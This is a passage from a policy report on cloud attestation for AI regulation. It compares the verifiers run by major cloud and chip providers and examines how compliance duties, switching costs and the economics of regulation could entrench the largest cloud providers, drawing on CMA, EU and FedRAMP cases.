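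| Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's | Amazon's key service, or the customer's own software | Amazon |
| Nvidia Remote Attestation Service | Nvidia's | Nvidia, though customers can do part of the work locally | Whoever operates the server |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel's for its processors, Nvidia's for GPUs | Intel | A cloud provider, or the customer |

On Microsoft's Azure, a protected virtual machine with an AMD processor must pass attestation before it can start. During boot, Azure Attestation checks the hardware's report and issues a signed token. The key store accepts this token and releases the keys that unlock the machine's disk. Microsoft runs the critical parts of Azure Attestation in their own enclave, and customers can inspect that enclave's attestation. Customers can also write the policy that Azure Attestation applies.

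Confidential Space runs a customer's program on a locked-down operating system from Google, inside a protected virtual machine. Google Cloud maintains the reference values and policies for its own verifier. In spring 2025 Google hired the security firm NCC Group to test the system, including a newer option to use Intel as the verifier. Google Cloud says it added that option for regulated industries, such as healthcare, whose rules may require the infrastructure and the attestation to come from different companies.

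Amazon has the most concentrated arrangement. The Nitro hypervisor, Amazon's software for dividing a server among customers, signs the attestation, and the signature traces back to AWS's own root certificate. Anyone can download the certificate and verify the signature. But according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, Amazon's key service can already read these attestations, while customers who use another company's service have to build the checks themselves.

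Amazon's attestation documents contain separate fingerprints for the whole enclave image, the operating system and the application, and can include one for the certificate used to sign the image. A regulator could therefore approve one exact version of a test program, or accept any version signed by a trusted auditor. The second option would spare the regulator from approving every update, but it would also let the auditor change the test without the regulator's consent.

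Nitro Enclaves have no GPUs. In September 2025, AWS introduced a related service that lets customers check the software on ordinary rented servers, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). A developer using Amazon can now attest to more of an AI system, although the Cambridge results apply only to the older enclaves.

Nvidia's attestation service compares evidence from a GPU with reference values for its drivers and firmware. A separate Nvidia service supplies those values, and Nvidia discloses that it collects users' IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. This data could help a regulator count chips, but it also shows Nvidia where some of its products are.

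Intel describes Trust Authority as a "neutral third-party verifier" because it operates separately from the cloud companies. A customer can apply the same policy to machines at Microsoft, Google and on its own premises. Intel is less neutral about the hardware, since it makes many of the processors that Trust Authority checks. For Nvidia GPUs, Trust Authority forwards the evidence to Nvidia and includes Nvidia's answer in its own result. Customers who use a local verifier instead still need reference values and certificate checks from Nvidia.

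### Do providers offer it as evidence for AI rules?

The five companies mostly sell attestation for privacy and security. Google says its verifier ensures that confidential data goes only to protected environments. AWS recommends the technology for sensitive data and for joint projects involving several organisations. The uses Nvidia lists are training on personal data, running models on company secrets and protecting models from theft.

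Some of the descriptions touch on regulation. Microsoft lists "auditing authorities" among the possible users of its results, and says customers want to verify where a machine is. In its listing on Microsoft's marketplace, Intel recommends an independent verifier for data under "heightened compliance". Neither company mentions AI rules in these passages, which could refer to a bank's privacy duties as easily as to an AI law.

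EQTY Lab, a start-up, worked with Intel and Nvidia on Verifiable Compute. AIwire (2024) reported at the product's launch that it records the data and code used in AI training and operation, and checks compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act. An Intel vice-president welcomed it as adding "another level of trust" to confidential computing. Intel supported this product, which was explicitly marketed for AI regulation, even though the documentation for its own verifier emphasises security.

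In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (2025), Tina Morrison of EQTY Lab, a former US health regulator, said that health companies still submitted test reports as PDFs, some containing screenshots. Morrison presented a medical imaging trial that produced signed records of the data, code and test results behind an AI model called MindEye 2, without showing an outside auditor the model itself. Morrison put the computing overhead at 10 per cent. Such records could help a company document what it did, but deciding whether it had complied with the EU AI Act would still take legal judgement.

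Most customers of AI companies could not yet ask for an attestation of this kind. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that Google and Amazon sell protected machines but don't offer attested answers through their main services for using AI models. It found no documentation of such a service from OpenAI or Anthropic. It judged that companies could adapt their existing technology to comply if a regulator required attested answers within two or three years.

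### When the operator is the company being checked

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware defeated some of these protections. A cloud provider under investigation would have the same access to its own machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes trusted execution environments as designed to resist attacks through software, but Schnabl and colleagues count memory encryption as a defence against physical attackers too. An earlier NCC Group review of Google's Confidential Space excluded physical attacks on the processor, so it could not show whether the product resists them.

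The risk depends on who is under scrutiny. If Anthropic ran an attested test on Amazon's servers, Amazon would have physical access to them and Anthropic would not. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but it would have to compromise its own security product to help Anthropic cheat. If Google tested Gemini in its own data centre, it would be the developer, the operator and perhaps also the verifier. Using Intel as the verifier would remove only that last role. AWS says in *Isolate data from your own operators* that its system has "zero operator access", but a regulator checking Amazon itself would want evidence from someone else.

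One remedy is to repeat the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to compromise every manufacturer's hardware to fake a matching set of results. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this would put the weights and the test questions in several enclaves, and a breach of any one could expose them.

A regulator could also keep the test server in its own building. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust only particular devices in a secure place, because someone who possesses a device can attack it in many ways. But the regulator would then have physical access to a machine holding the developer's weights, so the developer would have to trust the regulator not to extract them.

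## How hard it is to leave a provider once compliance depends on it

An attestation depends on a particular chip, verifier and set of keys, and a customer that changes cloud provider usually has to replace at least some of them. This adds to the ordinary difficulty of leaving. British and European competition authorities have found that very few cloud customers switch, even without an AI compliance regime.

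### Ordinary reasons to stay

Cloud providers have traditionally charged customers an egress fee for each gigabyte of data they move out. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, moving the weights of a large AI model (about 2 terabytes) would cost $100, while moving a 10-petabyte archive of training data would cost $500,000.

Rewriting software is often more expensive. A company that rents plain servers can find similar ones elsewhere, but a company that built its product around Amazon's databases or Google's AI chips has to adapt that product to move. Its engineers would also need time to learn another provider's tools.

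Contracts can also make it harder to leave. Under a committed-spend agreement, a customer promises to spend a certain amount, often over several years, in return for a discount. A customer that leaves early may have to pay for services it no longer uses. Software licences can also discourage switching when they make a program cost more to run on a rival's cloud.

### The British investigation

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, published the final decision in its cloud market investigation in July 2025. In such investigations, the CMA assesses whether features of a market harm competition, even if no company has broken the law. Here it looked at market shares, capacity, new customers, prices, profits, and how often customers switched providers or used several clouds.

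The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) gives these shares for Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024, as ranges to protect confidential figures:

| Provider | Basic computing and storage | Ready-made environments for building software |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. Large customers were more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but still tended to spend most of their money with one. The CMA concluded that technical and commercial barriers lock customers into their first choice, and that Microsoft and Amazon each have significant market power. Both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5 per cent above the competitive level, British customers would overpay by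 about £500 million a year.

Committed-spend agreements help keep customers with a provider, but the CMA found that they did not harm competition in their current form because rivals could profitably compete against them. It was much more critical of Microsoft's software licences. Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for products such as Windows Server than it charged its own cloud customers, which made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete for customers who needed those products.

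These findings are less informative about the largest AI developers. The CMA noted that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented AI chips in this way, and that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud. Anthropic's contracts with several providers, for example, are very different from those of a typical British business. A hospital or a software company that runs an AI model on its existing cloud is closer to the customers the CMA studied.

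### What Britain did next

The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in the cloud, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board chose to keep negotiating with both companies instead, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

Amazon and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch, even if they move only one service. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and Amazon 90. Google had told the investigation that 60 days was long enough, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. Amazon and Microsoft also agreed to charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

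The CMA expected AI coding agents to reduce some of the engineering work of switching. It also said that the effect of the companies' promises on customers' choice "remains to be seen", and planned to review progress after six months. *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, argued that large technology companies often find ways around regulators' directives and called for enforceable commitments. The new egress terms partly meet this objection because they become part of customers' contracts, but customers would have to enforce them themselves.

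The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so it opened a separate investigation into the company's business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026) reports that possible action includes limits on how Microsoft bundles its software. Such limits could make other clouds more attractive to customers who depend on Microsoft's programs.

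### The EU's gatekeeper decisions

The European Union went further on 8 December 2026 by designating Amazon and Microsoft as "gatekeepers" for cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA puts extra duties on very large digital platforms. The companies have six months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

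The Commission had opened its investigations in November 2025 and told both companies in June 2026 that it expected to designate them. According to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), neither cloud met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, so the Commission relied on a broader assessment of their position. It found that they were the EU's two largest cloud providers, that many businesses depended on them, and that proprietary technical features made switching difficult. It thought their investments in AI reinforced this dependence.

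*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that Amazon would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft's complaint has some merit, because Google's share is rising. If Google is still exempt when the duties apply, a customer may find it easier to move from Azure to Google than to move back.

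The DMA's duties should make it easier to transfer data, switch providers and use several clouds at once (Kitson, 2026, *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*). A further investigation into whether those duties suit the cloud is still open, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The Commission does not mention attestation in the summary of its reasons, but an encryption-key service that recognises only its own provider's machines is the sort of proprietary feature that concerned the Commission.

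### The end of switching charges

Another EU law, the Data Act, has applied since September 2025 to providers of every size, including those based outside the EU that serve customers there. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge customers for switching, as Penningtons' *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains. Until then they may charge only the direct cost. They can require at most two months' notice, and then normally have 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible.

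The ban applies only to customers who leave. Under Article 34, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, if a customer uses two clouds in parallel, each provider may still pass on the actual cost of moving data out. RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* (2025) notes that fixed-term contracts also remain lawful, though early termination fees must be proportionate. A customer could therefore move its data for free and still owe a substantial sum for ending its contract early.

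The technical duties depend on the service. Article 30, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a provider of basic servers and networks to take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence" at the new provider. For other services, the law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the old provider need not make sure that the exported data works elsewhere. Services built mostly for one customer are exempt from some of these rules, including the ban on switching charges. This exemption may matter to an AI developer with a specially designed computing cluster.

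These duties fall on the provider the customer is leaving. The Data Act does not require the new provider to recognise the old one's attestations, or a regulator to carry over an approval. However, providers must tell customers which services are very complex, costly or impossible to switch. A compliance service with no equivalent elsewhere should probably be on that list, so customers could at least find out before they build around it.

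### What compliance adds to a move

Suppose a company runs a medical AI model in an Amazon Nitro enclave and wants to move it to a protected virtual machine on Microsoft Azure. The regulator has approved the model and the software around it, and requires attestation that the company runs only the approved versions.

The weights would keep the same fingerprint if the company copied them exactly, so a test result tied to those weights could still be useful. But the company would have to repackage its program for Azure, with a different operating system, and this would change the software's measurements. The evidence would also be in a different format, because Amazon uses a compact binary document while Microsoft's service issues a web token with different fields. The regulator, or whoever checks the evidence for it, would need new reference values and software that could read the new format.

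The company may also have told Amazon's key service to decrypt the weights only for an enclave with the approved fingerprints. A key that Amazon generated inside that service can't leave it in readable form, so the company would have to decrypt the weights in the old environment and encrypt them again with a new key. It would then have to write new release rules at Microsoft. The move would be much easier if the company had generated the key itself and kept a copy.

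If the regulator trusted only Amazon's signature, the company would also need permission to use another verifier. A company that started on Intel-based machines could keep Intel's Trust Authority as its verifier when it switched providers, but one that started on Nitro would have to change verifiers.

A company would still need its old audit records after moving to another provider. The old provider's compliance tool may link each log entry to a legal requirement and produce reports for inspectors. The company could export the entries but lose the links and reports, and have to rebuild them. It might keep paying for its old account just to answer questions about past decisions. To check old attestations, it would also need the certificates and reference values that were valid at the time.

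The regulator might also require a new assessment, because the original approval covered the model in a particular environment. FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme, works somewhat like this. A software company whose product runs on an approved cloud can rely on that cloud's security controls for part of its own assessment. If it changes host, it has to show that the new cloud's controls cover the same requirements. Reassessment is reasonable, since a model that was secure in one data centre may be poorly protected in another, but a company moving its model might have to run both systems until the new approval arrived.

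AI coding agents could rewrite the program and its key rules quickly. They could do much less about a queue at the regulator.

### An illustrative calculation

In this example, which uses invented figures, a company spends £10 million a year on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft offers the same service for 8 per cent less. Switching would save the company £2.4 million over three years.

| Cost of moving | Amount |
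|---|---|
| Ordinary migration work | £0.9 million |
| Adapting measurements, key rules and audit records | £0.4 million |
| New assessment and certificate | £0.6 million |
| Running both systems while waiting for approval | £0.9 million |
| Total | £2.8 million |

Without the compliance costs, the company would gain £1.5 million by moving. But compliance adds £1.9 million, so it would lose £0.4 million and stays with Amazon. Ignoring interest, it should move only if:

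rival's discount × yearly bill × years > migration cost + compliance cost

To break even on a move from Amazon to Microsoft, the customer needs a discount equal to the total cost of moving divided by its three-year bill of £30 million. Ordinary migration costs alone require a discount of 3 per cent. With compliance costs included, Microsoft has to be more than 9.3 per cent cheaper to make the move worthwhile, so Amazon can charge this customer noticeably more than Microsoft does without losing it.

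Free data transfer would not change the result, because the example includes no egress fee. The Data Act bans the old provider's switching charges, but most of the £1.9 million would go to engineers, assessors and the new provider. If the regulator accepted the existing certificate and let the company move without a waiting period, the total would fall to £1.3 million and the company would switch.

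The customer's size also matters. Suppose a company with a £100 million yearly bill got the same 8 per cent discount and had ten times the migration and parallel-running costs, but paid the same for the assessment and technical changes. It would save £24 million and spend £19 million, so it would move. Fixed compliance costs therefore tend to make leaving harder for smaller customers. A customer that expects these costs can ask for a better price before it signs, but not if the rules arrive afterwards.

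### Google's check on Android phones

Attestation already has this kind of effect on phones. Many banking and official apps use Google's Play Integrity service to decide whether to trust an Android device. The app requests a signed verdict from Google, and the app's server uses it to decide whether to serve the user.

Google offers several levels of assurance. On phones with Android 13 or later, the ordinary "device integrity" verdict requires hardware-backed proof that the phone runs a version of Android that Google has certified and has a locked bootloader, which prevents someone from quietly replacing the operating system. GrapheneOS, an alternative system designed for stronger privacy and security, doesn't have that certification, so it fails this check even on Google's own Pixel phones with the bootloader locked.

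The phone's hardware can still identify GrapheneOS. Android has a separate attestation feature that reports which key signed the operating system. An app's developer can add GrapheneOS's keys to its own list of trusted systems and check the report without Play Integrity, and GrapheneOS's developers ask app makers to do this. So the verifier's list, rather than the hardware, excludes GrapheneOS users.

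In July 2025, the European Commission released a prototype app that lets people prove they are old enough to use a website without revealing their identity. The developers' notes for the Android version listed Google's Play Integrity as a planned feature, along with Apple's equivalent for iPhones. Critics objected that a public service could end up requiring a phone operating system approved by one of two American companies.

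GrapheneOS's developers also dispute that the check measures security well. They point out that Google's certification has let phones with old, unpatched software pass while their own up-to-date system fails. In 2025 Google began requiring a security update from the past year for its strongest verdict on newer Android versions. This addresses part of the complaint, but an app that accepts the ordinary verdict can still admit phones whose last security update is more than a year old.

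Officials have a reason to check devices, because an altered app or phone might let someone copy a proof of age and share it. The Commission responds to concerns about control by saying that the app is an open-source blueprint that member states can adapt. A country could therefore remove Play Integrity or add GrapheneOS to its own list. That helps less if users have to wait for a national authority to act. Someone can build a modified version of the app, but it is of little use unless the body that issues proofs of age accepts it.

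The case partly supports the concern about cloud attestation, because it shows that a company running a widely used verifier can shut out an alternative whose hardware produces valid evidence, without proving that the alternative is unsafe. It doesn't show that Google designed the check to exclude competitors, since Google presents it as protection against fraud and abuse. Cloud customers are also in a stronger position than most phone users. A large AI developer can negotiate with its provider and its regulator, while a person who needs one official app may buy another phone.

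### What providers offer in reply

Providers can point to common standards such as the Entity Attestation Token, a format for attestations published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. A common format would save a regulator from writing a new reader for every cloud, but the measurements would still differ because the underlying software would. The Data Act also provides for interoperability standards, and Amazon and Microsoft have told the CMA that they will extend relevant ones to Britain. These could help customers export records, but a standard for moving data does not settle whether a safety approval still applies after the move.

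Open-source verifiers such as Veraison and Trustee, which companies in the confidential-computing industry support, go further by letting a customer or regulator run the check on its own machines. A company that used one from the start could keep much of its policy when it changed clouds and would not need the old provider's verifier. It would still need certificates and reference values from the chipmakers, and someone would have to extend the verifier to any hardware it did not already support. Using an open-source verifier could remove a large part of the technical work in the example, but the company would still need a new assessment and have to wait for approval.

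Microsoft made broader promises in its AI Access Principles, which Brad Smith announced in Barcelona in February 2024. It said it would make its AI models and tools widely available, let developers choose how to sell their software, and help Azure customers export their data to another provider. It also promised not to use confidential information from developers' work on Azure to compete with them.

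That last promise is useful if a compliance regime gives Microsoft more information about its customers. The export promise helps with ordinary switching, although the Data Act now gives EU customers firmer rights. But the principles focus on access to models, tools and data, and do not commit Microsoft to making attestation policies or regulatory approvals work on a rival's cloud. A customer that wanted this commitment would have to negotiate it into its contract before relying on Azure for compliance.

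## Whether compliance duties strengthen the largest providers

The costs of moving help a provider keep its existing customers. Compliance duties could also leave those customers with fewer providers to move to, because small cloud companies might be unable to afford to comply or to get approval. AI rules are too new for a direct test of this, but economists have studied the same question in other industries since the 1970s.

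### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has five steps:

1. Compliance has fixed costs, which a provider pays however many customers it has.
2. A large provider spreads those costs over more revenue.
3. Officials rely on large companies' expertise when they write the rules, so the rules tend to suit those companies.
4. Approval becomes a condition of sale, so customers can't buy from a provider that lacks it.
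5. Approved incumbents therefore win more customers or can charge higher prices.

Suppose a rule costs every provider $10 million a year:

| Provider's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% |

If the smallest of these providers had a profit margin of 8 per cent, it would go from earning $8 million to losing $2 million. The largest provider's profit would barely change.

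The gap is this wide only because the whole cost is assumed to be fixed. In practice, some costs rise with size, since a hyperscaler has more buildings to guard and more customers to check. If the rule cost $1 million plus 0.5 per cent of revenue, the $100 million provider would pay 1.5 per cent of its revenue and the $10 billion provider 0.51 per cent. The smaller provider would still be worse off, but it could probably survive.

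How much compliance duties favour the largest providers also depends on what they cost. The Commerce Department expected a provider to spend 274 hours setting up the customer checks it proposed in 2024. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is $27,400, or about 0.03 per cent of revenue for a provider with $100 million in revenue. Guards and defences strong enough to protect a leading AI model's weights would cost far more, so the risk of favouring large providers is a much stronger argument against a strict data-centre licence than against basic identity checks.

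The economist Sam Peltzman has pointed out that large drug companies can pay for the trials American regulators require far more easily than small innovators can. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he also blames the costs of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on bank safety, for the exit of many smaller banks. The number of American banks had been falling for decades before the law, so it can't explain the whole decline. Peltzman argues that even a rule that does more good than harm may weaken competition.

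### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of how companies shape rules. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry with enough political influence will try to use the government's power to compel people, which no company has.

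Stigler thought an industry would usually rather have limits on new competitors than cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a licensing requirement keeps them out. When he wrote, the American airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many lorries, roads were good, and railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel lorries and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and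 so competed with the train, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

This is good evidence that an established industry can shape a safety rule to its advantage, since weight limits also protect roads. But the political process can favour small firms too. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, while the largest got 3.8 per cent. Stigler concluded that small firms have more influence over regulation than they would have over an unregulated market. A ProMarket review of his article, fifty years after its publication, listed overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

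The cloud industry's record so far fits the cautious version of the argument better. Microsoft offered to help governments write the licence it proposed, but Oracle and Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule, even though Oracle would probably have qualified for the rule's most favourable status.

### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

A large company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive rivals out and can only hope to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

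Their model has one large firm and many small ones that take the market price as given. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less and the price goes up. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If it keeps its output the same, the model implies:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × (1 − s)e ÷ [(1 − s)e + d]

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. The large firm's market share is s, while e measures how strongly the small firms' supply responds to price and d measures how strongly customers' demand does.

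Suppose the large provider has 60 per cent of the market, e is 1 and d is 0.4. The fraction is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half. If a rule adds 10 cents to the small providers' cost of each chip-hour, the price rises by 5 cents. A large provider whose own cost rises by 2 cents then earns an extra 3 cents on every chip-hour, which its customers pay through the higher price. If customers could easily buy their own chips or rent abroad, d would be much higher and the price would barely rise.

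However, Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the classic theory concerns variable costs, which grow with every unit sold. A $10 million licence is a fixed cost. Once a small provider has paid it, supplying another chip-hour costs the same as before, so the provider has no new reason to raise its price. The large provider benefits only if the cost makes some rivals close or deters others from entering.

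Compliance duties for AI would add both variable and fixed costs. Each customer check costs money, and attested hardware may run more slowly, so both could raise small providers' prices straight away. Guards, inspections and a written compliance programme are closer to fixed costs, and their effect on competition might take years to appear.

Customers may still be better off under such a rule. Salop and Scheffman allow for cases in which the change makes the product valuable enough that buyers gain despite a higher price. An AI developer, for example, might be willing to pay 5 cents more per chip-hour if its model became much harder to steal.

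### When the law requires a company's approval

Credit ratings show what can happen when the law depends on a private company's judgement. Agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. From the 1970s the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the grades of a few recognised agencies into its rules. At the end of 2000 only three agencies had that recognition.

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, called the result a "regulatory licence". Credit rating agencies could decide what a legal rule meant in practice, which gave them substantial market power. For example, an SEC rule required money market funds to buy only highly rated bonds, so a borrower who wanted their money had to get a rating. Just after the agencies' ratings of mortgage investments had failed badly in the financial crisis, Partnoy (2009), in *Statement of Professor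 Frank Partnoy*, told the SEC that agencies could therefore issue poor ratings and still find buyers.

In 1995 Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, called regulators' use of ratings a "chronic sickness". Partnoy found it odd that an incumbent would object, and suggested that Moody's might have expected to do better under open competition. Congress tried to remove ratings from federal rules in 2010, but regulators continued to rely on them widely.

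A cloud provider could get a regulatory licence if an AI rule accepted attestations only from its verifier, or allowed powerful models to run only in its approved data centres. Developers would then have to buy from it even if they thought a rival's service was safer. An attestation is easier to check than a credit rating, because a forged signature fails verification immediately, whereas it may take years to discover that a rating was wrong. But someone must still decide which software counts as safe, and a verifier that decides this for a regulator has some of the power Partnoy described.

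### Web companies after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-measured comparison from a digital market. From 25 May 2018, regulators could fine companies up to 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue for violating it. The regulation made website operators more cautious about outside vendors, which supply services such as advertising, visitor counts and video and often receive visitors' personal data.

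Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. An automated browser, set up to look like a visitor from France, opened each homepage just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4.

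To see whether large vendors fared better, the researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds the squares of all vendors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many small firms scores close to zero. Each vendor's share was its percentage of all links between websites and vendors.

| Type of vendor | Index before | Index a week after | Change after a week | Change after 27 weeks |
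|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Visitor measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the overall increase in concentration. Without them, the index fell by 6.2 per cent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose after the GDPR.

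The fixed-cost argument does not explain this very well, because compliance costs were unlikely to drive vendors out within a week. The websites chose which vendors to keep, and they may have thought that the big vendors' products were better or that a well-known company was more likely to follow the law. A hospital facing a new AI rule could reason the same way and choose Microsoft over a smaller cloud provider that complied equally well.

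By the end of 2018 the increase had disappeared, except in advertising and a few small categories. Websites may have become less careful about compliance, because regulators imposed no GDPR fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Advertising, where the increase persisted, was the category that regulators had scrutinised most. An AI rule that officials enforced from the start could have a more lasting effect.

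Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later figures, because websites had been adding vendors for years and the researchers had no good comparison group unaffected by the law. They also had no data on prices. The hosting category includes fonts, videos and pieces of website code as well as companies such as Amazon Web Services, so its figures are not a direct test of the cloud market.

The market for privacy compliance tools changed too. Websites' use of vendors selling these tools more than doubled by the end of the year, and the index for the category rose by 56.5 per cent. The category was tiny at the start, with about one vendor for every 50 sites, and the classification left out new entrants. The rise may therefore be overstated, but it is a reason to watch who supplies the compliance tools as well as who supplies the service.

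### Approved clouds for the US government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is closer to a licence for data centres. The Obama administration created it in 2011 so that federal agencies would not each have to examine the same cloud service. A provider prepares one set of security documents that several agencies can use. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* says authorisation can help companies win more government business.

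Suppose a start-up sells scheduling software to government hospitals and runs it on a cloud that FedRAMP has already authorised. The cloud provider guards the building, so the start-up can mark that security control "Inherited" and, under FedRAMP's instructions, write only that word in the description. The start-up may share other duties, such as encryption, with the provider. It has to meet some alone, such as deciding which of its employees can see patients' data. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of three software services that rely on one separately authorised host.

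If security would cost the start-up $3 million and the host covers half, the start-up saves $1.5 million, which could decide whether it enters the market. But the host must be authorised. In its simplified process for low-risk software, FedRAMP defines an inherited control as one that comes from an authorised infrastructure or platform provider. A small cloud company without authorisation can't offer this saving, even if its security is just as good.

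Inherited controls can therefore increase competition between software companies while sending more of them to the same few clouds. FedRAMP's public marketplace had 648 entries in May 2026, many from small companies and many still without an authorisation. Its main list shows how many agencies have authorised or reused each service but not which cloud the service runs on, so the list alone can't be used to check whether services are concentrated on a few clouds.

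A few names reveal which cloud hosts the service. Databricks, a data analysis company, has one service on AWS GovCloud with five authorisations and another on Azure with one. Project Hosts also lists one service on each, with eight authorisations on Azure and one on AWS. These examples confirm that some software companies use more than one host, but they are far too few to show which cloud is ahead. To find out whether inheritance has concentrated the market, a researcher would need to know the host of every service and its history over several years.

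FedRAMP has also become quicker. TechRadar's *The US Government is signing a whole load of cloud computing contracts* reports that it approved 114 services in the 2025 fiscal year, more than twice as many as the year before, and credits a more automated process. Faster approval helps newcomers more than incumbents, because newcomers need authorisation to make their first sale and incumbents already have it.

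### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In 2021, after Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies its most advanced security package free for up to a year and sent consultants to install it.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in November 2024 that the offer was also a sales plan. Former Microsoft employees said the company expected agencies to keep the package after the free period because removing it would be costly and disruptive. The full licence cost nearly 60 per cent more than the one many agencies had. The employees said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, later paid for the upgrade. They also expected the offer to increase use of Azure and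 take business from Amazon.

Microsoft's sales staff advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, since Microsoft's package covered the same work. The security companies Trellix and Proofpoint told ProPublica that they had lost federal business as a result. Some legal experts thought the deals avoided the usual competition for government contracts and might have broken procurement or antitrust law, though the reporting does not describe any court ruling that they did.

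Microsoft said its "sole goal" was to meet an urgent request from the administration. It said agencies did not have to buy the licences afterwards and could use other suppliers, and that competitors should ask why their own products fell short. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors. Microsoft initially told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust concerns. Tim Wu, the adviser who took the call, denied approving anything, and Microsoft then described the call as an informal conversation.

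Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and the most prominent one who gave his name now works for Trellix. But they agreed on the main points, and agencies did start paying. The case is good evidence that an established supplier can turn a government's demand for better security into lasting sales, though no rule required agencies to choose Microsoft. It doesn't show that Microsoft shaped the demand, since the administration asked for help after a real attack.

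### A product too widely used to refuse

In March 2026 ProPublica reported on what happened when a regulator doubted a product that customers already depended on. The product, GCC High, is a group of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its own review that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but Microsoft's answers were incomplete. In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 detailed technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new team took over in 2024 and also reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

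FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. It explained in an internal summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product, which the rules had allowed them to do during the review.

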